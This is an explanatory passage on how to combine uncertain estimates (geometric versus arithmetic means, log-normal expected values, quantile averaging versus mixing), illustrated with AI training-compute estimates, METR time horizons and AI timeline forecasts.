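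A lower bound of zero makes the rule useless because the answer is then always zero. Zero is usually a safe but uninformative bound. It is better to use the smallest value that seems at all believable, and to make the upper bound equally generous. If one bound is an extreme limit and the other is only somewhat unlikely, the estimate will lean towards the extreme one.

OpenStax suggests raising the estimate by "an order or two of magnitude" if the true value seems closer to the upper bound. That makes sense only when the bounds are very far apart. Raising the estimate of the moose's mass by one order of magnitude gives about 3,000 kg, three times the mass of the car. A weighted geometric mean changes the estimate less and always stays within the bounds. With a weight of three-quarters on the upper bound, it gives 562 kg for the moose.

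### When the expected value is needed

The square-root rule gives a typical value, which is the wrong figure for a budget or any other total. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost 1 million or 100 million dollars. The geometric mean is 10 million, but the expected value is 50.5 million. A government that funded 100 such projects would spend 5.05 billion on average, but would have only 1 billion if it had set aside 10 million for each.

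For a log-normal quantity with bounds equally far out on the logarithmic scale, the rule gives the median. The expected value is higher by the factor exp(σ²/2) given earlier. To find σ, someone has to decide how likely the truth is to lie between the bounds. If each bound is k standard deviations from the middle, then

σ = ln(high/low) / 2k

expected value = √(low × high) × exp(σ²/2)

Vasco Grilo raised this correction in a comment on *Making better estimates with scarce information*, saying that people often use the geometric mean of two percentiles as if it were the expected value. In base-10 logarithms, the correction adds 1.15s² to the exponent of the middle value, where s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude. If the bounds are 10 and 100, each one standard deviation from the middle value, s is 0.5. The exponent then rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + 1.15 × 0.25 = 1.7875, and the estimate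 from about 32 to 61.

The same two bounds can imply very different expected values:

| Chance that the truth lies between 10 and 100 | k | Median | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.58 | 32 | 35 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 32 | 40 |
| 68% | 1 | 32 | 61 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 32 | 136 |

In the last row, the expected value is above the upper bound. The median is the same in every row, so it is easier to defend when nobody knows how much confidence to place in the bounds.

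People also tend to overstate that confidence. Alpert and Raiffa found in 1969 that when people gave ranges meant to contain the truth half the time, twice as many true values fell outside as inside. The blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) proposes setting bounds as one normally would and then making the range about 1.5 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. Its example is the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yards. Bounds of 20,000 and 100,000 have a geometric mean of about 45,000, and widening them gives 13,000 and 150,000. The true number was 89,214, which the original range also contained.

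Widening a range equally in both directions on this scale doesn't change its geometric mean, but it greatly raises the expected value. If we treat the original bounds as a 50% range, the log-normal expected value is about 91,000 yards. With the widened bounds it is about 222,000, which is implausible for any career. Most of the increase comes from an upper tail that the log-normal formula adds and nobody had considered. Grilo suggests cutting off the distribution, or capping its values, where the log-normal no longer seems realistic.

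### Pinsent's comparison of point and interval estimates

Stan Pinsent's *Making better estimates with scarce information* examines what people lose by calculating with single figures (point estimates) instead of distributions built from ranges (interval estimates). Both methods give the same expected product if the factors are independent and the point estimates are expected values. In a road-trip example, the expected fuel cost was $49.18 either way, although the point estimate doesn't show how uncertain the cost is.

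Dividing by the expected value of Y introduces an error, because the expected value of 1/Y is not 1 divided by the expected value of Y. If Y is log-normal, the result is too low by a factor of exp(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of ln Y. For 90% ranges whose upper bound is 1.2, 2 and 10 times the lower bound, Pinsent found shortfalls of 0.3%, 4.3% and 39%.

The error was much larger when Pinsent estimated the number of habitable planets in the galaxy by dividing the number of stars by the number of stars per habitable planet. The low and high bounds for each input were two to three orders of magnitude apart. Point estimates gave 100 million planets, while distributions gave an expected value of 3.5 billion and a median of 220 million.

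Medians avoid this particular problem because the median of a ratio of independent log-normal quantities is the ratio of their medians. The square-root rule also works well here. Pinsent's 90% range for the number of planets runs from 4.7 million to 11 billion. The geometric mean of its ends is 227 million, but that is only about a fifteenth of the expected value.

Neither figure is much help to someone who wants to know whether humans are alone; they need the whole distribution. Pinsent's rough calculation gave an expected 4,700 alien neighbours along with a 25–50% chance that there are none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* likewise argues that the average over all the possibilities may be a crowded galaxy even though it would be unsurprising to see no sign of any aliens.

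In the original March 2023 version of *Making better estimates with scarce information*, Pinsent recommended the geometric mean for combining figures that are far apart, because a high ratio between them suggests a right-skewed distribution. This supports using a log-normal model, but not summarizing it with the geometric mean, because skew raises the expected value above the median. In one of Pinsent's examples, the 90% range is 0.5 to 50 planets per star. The geometric mean is 5, but the post argues that the expected number should be closer to the log-normal figure of 13 than to the normal one of 25.

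After Grilo's comments, Pinsent revised the post to favour the expected value of a log-normal distribution, treating the two figures as a 90% range by default. For 1 and 10 planets per star this gives 4.04, which lies between the geometric and arithmetic means. The expected value is better for totals, but it is unreliable for very wide ranges. If the bounds are five orders of magnitude apart, it exceeds the upper bound.

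It also fails for the project that costs either 1 million or 100 million dollars. Treating those figures as a 90% range gives 26.6 million, about half the true expected value of 50.5 million. The arithmetic mean is right here because the two costs are the only possible outcomes.

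## Combining estimates of AI compute, cost and timelines

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that developers use to train an AI model. Companies often don't publish it, so outsiders estimate it by multiplication. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, the research organisation gives this method for cases where the hardware is known:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

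Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs. For example, OpenAI reported that training its largest ImageGPT model took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 30%, the training run used an estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If the model's design is known, compute can also be estimated from its parameters and training data. For language models of the usual kind, compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are word fragments. Epoch AI used parameters and dataset size to estimate 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations and doesn't average the two estimates, because the hardware method usually needs a guess about utilisation.

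An error in any factor multiplies the result, so errors add up on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI therefore states its uncertainty as a factor in either direction, with three levels of confidence:

| Label | 90% interval | Typical reason | Log-normal mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times | Only utilisation is unknown | 1.25 |
| Likely | Within 10 times | An unreported number format could change compute by a factor of 4 | 2.7 |
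| Speculative | Within 31 times | Training time and hardware are both uncertain | 8.8 |

The last column assumes that the recorded value is the median of a log-normal distribution. That column matters when adding up compute across many models, but the median is enough to decide whether a model is more likely than not to exceed a threshold. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is classed as speculative, so its interval runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the distribution is log-normal, the chance that GPT-4 used more than 10²⁵ FLOP is about 64%.

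### Power, cost and sums

Epoch AI also multiplies factors together to estimate a training run's power draw. One factor is server overhead, the ratio of a whole server's power to that of its AI chips. A server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kW and the chips alone draw 5.6 kW, so the database uses an overhead of 1.82. As a check, Epoch took the geometric mean of the overhead across the hardware in its database, weighted by the number of notable models trained on each type, and got 1.79. The ratios are so close together that the choice of mean makes little difference.

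The choice of mean matters more for costs. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute spending on Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. The arithmetic mean of the two ends is $28 million. Their geometric mean is $16 million, which is close to the published median and would equal it if the distribution were log-normal.

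Logarithms are less convenient when a total is a sum. Training compute includes pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, and post-training, which refines its behaviour. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so an error in the post-training estimate hardly affected the total. That changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to make heavy post-training worthwhile.

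Suppose post-training used between 10% and 200% of the pre-training compute. These bounds differ by a factor of 20, but the resulting estimates of total training compute, 1.1 and 3 times the pre-training compute, differ by a factor of only 2.7. The geometric mean of the percentages is 45%, which gives a total of 1.45 times the pre-training compute, while the geometric mean of the two totals is 1.82 times. Adding up the parts within each scenario before averaging is safer, since the total is the quantity of interest.

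Estimates may also differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably used more. Averaging a figure that includes experiments with one that excludes them does not give a meaningful estimate of either quantity.

### Completion times at METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what AI can do by the time people need for the same work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. They timed skilled people on most of their tasks and gave each of these tasks a length t, the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The main exception was a set of seven research tasks, to which they assigned a fixed eight hours.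 They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times were roughly log-normal and because it predicted the models' performance better than the arithmetic mean. The second reason is better evidence than a theoretical argument, since the task lengths are meant to predict performance.

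The size of the effect depends on how widely the times are spread. In a side experiment, people took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four coding tasks, which have a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes and an arithmetic mean of 46.25. If times on every task were spread this widely, using arithmetic means would make every task 1.41 times as long. Every time horizon would grow by the same factor, because multiplying task length t and horizon h by the same number leaves the curve unchanged. The doubling time would still be about 207 days over 2019–2025, but forecast dates for reaching a given horizon would move about 100 days earlier, because a factor of 1.41 is half a doubling. If times varied more on long tasks than on short ones, the trend itself would also change.

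The choice of whose time to measure can matter more than the choice of average. On a few of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Kwa and colleagues also left out failed attempts, partly because contractors had a financial incentive to give up early. This makes the task lengths too short, and no average of the successful times can correct for it. The problem is greatest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

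Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not necessarily equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The geometric mean is still a sensible way to combine several people's times on one task, but a tenfold increase in the time horizon can represent very different amounts of progress.

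### Skewed logarithms

Taking logarithms doesn't always remove skew. An analysis of language models released between March 2023 and September 2025 measured how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability fell. For each of twelve capability levels, it fitted a line to the logarithm of the least compute any model had needed so far to reach that level. The fitted rates of decline, in orders of magnitude per year, were 0.32, 0.75, 0.93, 1.04, 1.05, 1.20, 1.22, 1.22, 1.41, 1.85, 2.32 and 4.48.

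| Method | Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Median slope | 1.21 | 16 times |
| Mean slope | 1.48 | 30 times |
| Mean slope, weighted by judgement | 1.76 | 57 times |
| Arithmetic mean of the yearly factors | 3.40 | about 2,500 times |

Averaging the slopes is the same as taking the geometric mean of the yearly factors. This removes most of the distortion, but the slope of 4.48 (a 30,000-fold reduction per year) still pulls the mean up. The mean of the other eleven slopes is 1.21, the same as the median. The weights raise the mean further because they leave out the three highest levels that have slopes, where progress was fairly slow (slopes of 0.32, 1.05 and 0.75).

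The mean and median differed much more when the analysis included models with less reliable compute estimates. The mean slope rose to 4.53, about a 34,000-fold reduction per year, while the median rose only to 1.85, or 70-fold. One slope was 16.4, based on models released within about nine weeks of each other. Extending such a short-term drop to a full year gives an absurdly large figure. The median is the better summary of these slopes, but it doesn't show whether progress is faster at some levels than at others. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

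### When two methods disagree

Forecasters have long tried to infer AI timelines from compute. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra developed a framework called "bio-anchors", which Kwa and colleagues describe as relating training compute to the length of the tasks that AI would need to perform to transform society. Compute estimates can still differ by several orders of magnitude, and each may have its own range of uncertainty.

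Suppose one method of estimating the compute needed for some capability centres on 10²⁵ FLOP and another on 10²⁹. Each gives a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. There are two common ways to combine the distributions.

Quantile averaging takes the same percentile from each distribution and averages the logarithms. The medians have logarithms of 25 and 29, which average 27. One standard deviation higher, the logarithms are 26 and 30, which average 28. The same happens at every percentile, so the result is a log-normal distribution with a median of 10²⁷, whose standard deviation is still one order of magnitude. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that quantile averaging preserves the shape of distributions that differ only in location and scale.

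Mixing instead averages the probabilities. It amounts to tossing a coin to choose a method and then drawing a value from that method's distribution. By the formula in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, the variance of the mixture is the average variance of the methods plus the variance of their centres:

s² = (1² + 1²)/2 + ((25 − 27)² + (29 − 27)²)/2 = 1 + 4 = 5

The standard deviation is √5, or 2.2 orders of magnitude.

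| | Quantile averaging | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | 1 | 2.2 |
| 90% interval | 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²³ to 1.9 × 10³⁰ |
| Chance of a value within 10 times the median | 68% | 16% |
| Expected value | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁹ |

*Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that both ways of combining forecasts give the same mean. Here the logarithms have the same mean, but the expected number of FLOP differs by a factor of 50. The shared median is also misleading. The mixture has peaks at 10²⁵ and 10²⁹, and its median lies between them, where both methods assign little probability. Small changes in the weights can also move the mixture's median a long way. If the lower method gets 60% of the weight instead of 50%, the mixture's median falls from 10²⁷ to about 9 × 10²⁵, while quantile averaging gives a median of 4 × 10²⁶.

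In an online forum debate about pooling probabilities, one participant favoured the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Another objected with the example of a choice between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 500 or nothing. Two experts put the chance of winning at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%, which makes it worth only about 5. If the sceptical expert said one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.001%, so one extreme opinion could effectively veto the gamble.

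The participants largely agreed that the arithmetic mean of probabilities is right when exactly one expert's assumptions are correct and nobody knows whose. The defender of the geometric mean still preferred it for experts who had each weighed all the considerations, but became less confident during the debate. A card example showed that no average is always right. Players A, B and C are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king. A and B see only their own cards, and each gives C a 50% chance of holding the highest. A player with the king would have said 0%, so C must have it, and the correct answer is 100%.

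The same distinction applies to the compute estimates. If the two methods rest on incompatible theories, mixing is appropriate because it treats their disagreement as real uncertainty and keeps both possibilities open. If both are noisy measurements of the same thing, such as estimates of one training run from its hardware and from its benchmark scores, quantile averaging makes more sense because it treats the disagreement as something like sampling error. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* makes a similar recommendation for disease forecasts.

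A standard deviation of one order of magnitude looks too small here, even for noisy measurements. If both methods were unbiased and had independent errors with that standard deviation, they would differ by four orders of magnitude or more only about once in 200 cases. At least one of them is probably biased or overconfident, and finding out which would be more useful than averaging them. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that mixing well-calibrated forecasts gives a range that is too wide, while quantile averaging can give one that is too narrow if the forecasts are overconfident. It proposes a compromise between the two.

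### Timelines, starting dates and "never"

How forecasters pool their evidence can also change a predicted date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with AI 2027, their 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario. Pooling by category gave 58–66%, and they settled on roughly 65%. Pooling the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, both of which they considered less informative.

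Without allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the scenario's final stage would end in mid-2029 at 65% and in mid-2028 at 84%. The median is higher than the mean, so a few slow results must be pulling the mean down. One was on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose by only 2.5 points by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 13. In July 2026, after more results had come in, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised their overall figure to about 75%.

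Forecasts of a date raise a further problem. Suppose that in 2026 three people expect some AI milestone in 2, 5 and 50 years. The arithmetic mean is 19 years, the geometric mean 7.9 and the median 5. These correspond to 2045, late 2033 and 2031. The geometric mean, however, depends on the date from which we count:

| Waits counted from | Geometric mean of the waits | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 40.4 years | 2040.4 |
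| 2024 | 11.3 years | 2035.3 |
| 2026 | 7.9 years | 2033.9 |
| 2027.9 | 2.5 years | 2030.4 |

The arithmetic mean stays at 2045 and the median at 2031 in every row. The geometric mean depends on the starting date because a calendar, unlike compute, has no natural zero. An early starting date makes the waits more alike in proportion and moves the geometric mean towards the arithmetic mean. A starting date just before the earliest forecast makes one wait almost zero, which lowers the geometric mean. The most defensible starting date is the date on which people gave their answers, but anyone who reports a geometric mean of waits should state which date they used.

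If the third person answers "never" instead of 50 years, neither mean gives a finite date. Leaving that answer out gives a geometric mean of 3.2 years, so a more sceptical answer produces an earlier forecast. Replacing "never" with 100 years gives 10 years, and replacing it with 1,000 gives 21.5, so the result depends on an arbitrary number. The median is still 5 years. It is the best choice for most timeline surveys because it gives a date as long as more than half of the people name one.

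### Forecasts that shared a bias

A median is still wrong if most people err in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

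| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
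| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate was a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait was less than two, so the estimate was too long by a factor of about 17.

A single correction factor wouldn't have fixed these forecasts, because the revenue forecast was only a few months late and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd traces part of the error to early 2025, when it was unclear whether progress would continue at its faster pace since 2024 or return to the older trend. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Other forecasters had the same evidence, which may explain why so many were wrong in the same direction.
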